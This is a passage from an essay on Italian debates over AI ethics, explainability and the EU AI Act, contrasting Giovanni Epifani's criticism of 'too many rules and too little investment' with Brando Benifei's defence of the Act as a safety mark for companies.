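At the Fondazione Bassetti, Epifani criticised talk of redefining an ethical model inherent in a machine. He said the proper subject was a social ethics, which changes as AI changes work, society and the economy. De Laurentiis quotes a softer version of this view from the book, in which ethics can be written into code but should first be "engraved in the awareness of users".

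The objection is useful when a company tries to shift its responsibilities elsewhere. If an employer's software rejects every applicant over fifty, the supplier's ethical code for its algorithm is no defence, because people chose the software, set its criteria and acted on its results.

User awareness is not enough, however. Developers decide how a chatbot will respond to someone who asks for help with suicide or for instructions to make a poison, and they train it accordingly. Those are ethical decisions, whatever one calls them, and they take effect inside the machine. The users who most need protection may also be the least able to protect themselves. The foundation's own criteria reflect this by including fundamental rights and security in the design from the beginning.

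Users need transparency because they can only judge an AI system if they can see something of how it works. Epifani wants clear rules for the relationship between those who produce knowledge and those who use it, now that AI mediates between them. At the Fondazione Bassetti he pointed to explainable AI, which is research into methods that show why a system gave a particular result. For a refused loan, such a method might show that the applicant's income had the most influence and their postcode had a little. The applicant could then correct a wrong figure, and a regulator could ask why the system used the postcode.

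This works less well for chatbots. A large language model has billions of weights, and no short list of factors accounts for a paragraph of its text. The model can write an explanation of its answer, but a plausible explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. De Laurentiis reports the book's view that such limits are often real, but that people shouldn't accept opacity as inherent and unavoidable. That is a reasonable demand on researchers and suppliers, but it leaves open whether a hospital or a town council should use an opaque system in the meantime.

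Mille had a different worry, about who shapes how the public sees AI. He said that leaving this to technicians alone would be a new colonialism, in which language again served as a means of control. That is fair, although Microsoft's own advertising also shapes the public's view considerably.

### The AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires some transparency elsewhere, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Under the original timetable, most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026.

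A day after that date, the news site Affaritaliani published *AI Act, Epifani* (Feleppa, 2026), an interview in which he approved of the Act's protections on transparency and high-risk uses but thought the real problem was Europe's industrial gap with the United States and China. The headline quotes him as saying that Brussels had produced "too many rules and too little investment". The interview develops two of his premises from 2023, Europe's conservative approach and its lack of sovereignty, and shows that he meant "conservative" at least partly as a complaint.

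His approval of the transparency and high-risk rules is consistent with the twelve criteria, which include transparency, recognisability and proportionality to risk. His complaint about the number of rules is harder to reconcile with them. Turning all twelve into enforceable duties would require a long regulation, parts of which would be stricter than the Act. Epifani could reply that he objects to overlapping rules and paperwork, and that these burden small firms without legal departments most. His complaint that there is too little investment is separate, because repealing rules would not by itself build data centres.

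Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament for the Partito Democratico, steered the Act through parliament as its co-rapporteur. He defended it about two years before it was due to apply, so he was not answering Epifani. Alfieri, in *European rules an added value also for companies*, reported his argument that the rules would also be a guarantee for companies. Benifei compared AI with toys and medical devices, which carry a European safety mark. A buyer who trusts the mark doesn't have to inspect the product. He also denied that the Act was keeping new technology out of Europe, and said the blocked applications resulted from a dispute over a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

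Benifei (2025) later wrote in *La costruzione dell'AI Act* that innovation needs clear and binding rules if it is to serve society. As one of the Act's main negotiators, he has an obvious stake in its reputation. Alfieri also reported his view that firms would need public funds to comply, and that they should start adapting early and voluntarily to avoid being unprepared, as many had been for the EU's data protection regulation.

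Despite the headline, Benifei and Epifani both support protections for high-risk uses and want more money, although Benifei was talking about the cost of compliance and Epifani about industrial strength. They disagree on whether the rules as a whole help or hinder business.

The answer may depend on the type of business. Epifani's worry is serious for European companies that build AI, which have to bear the cost of the rules while competing with much larger American and Chinese rivals. Benifei has the better case when it comes to companies that buy AI, which by Epifani's own premise of 2023 will include nearly all small Italian firms. The parliamentary inquiry found that more than half of Italian firms counted worries about privacy, security and reliability, along with a lack of digital skills, among the main obstacles to adopting AI fully. Rules that made suppliers deal with those worries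 could encourage such firms to buy.
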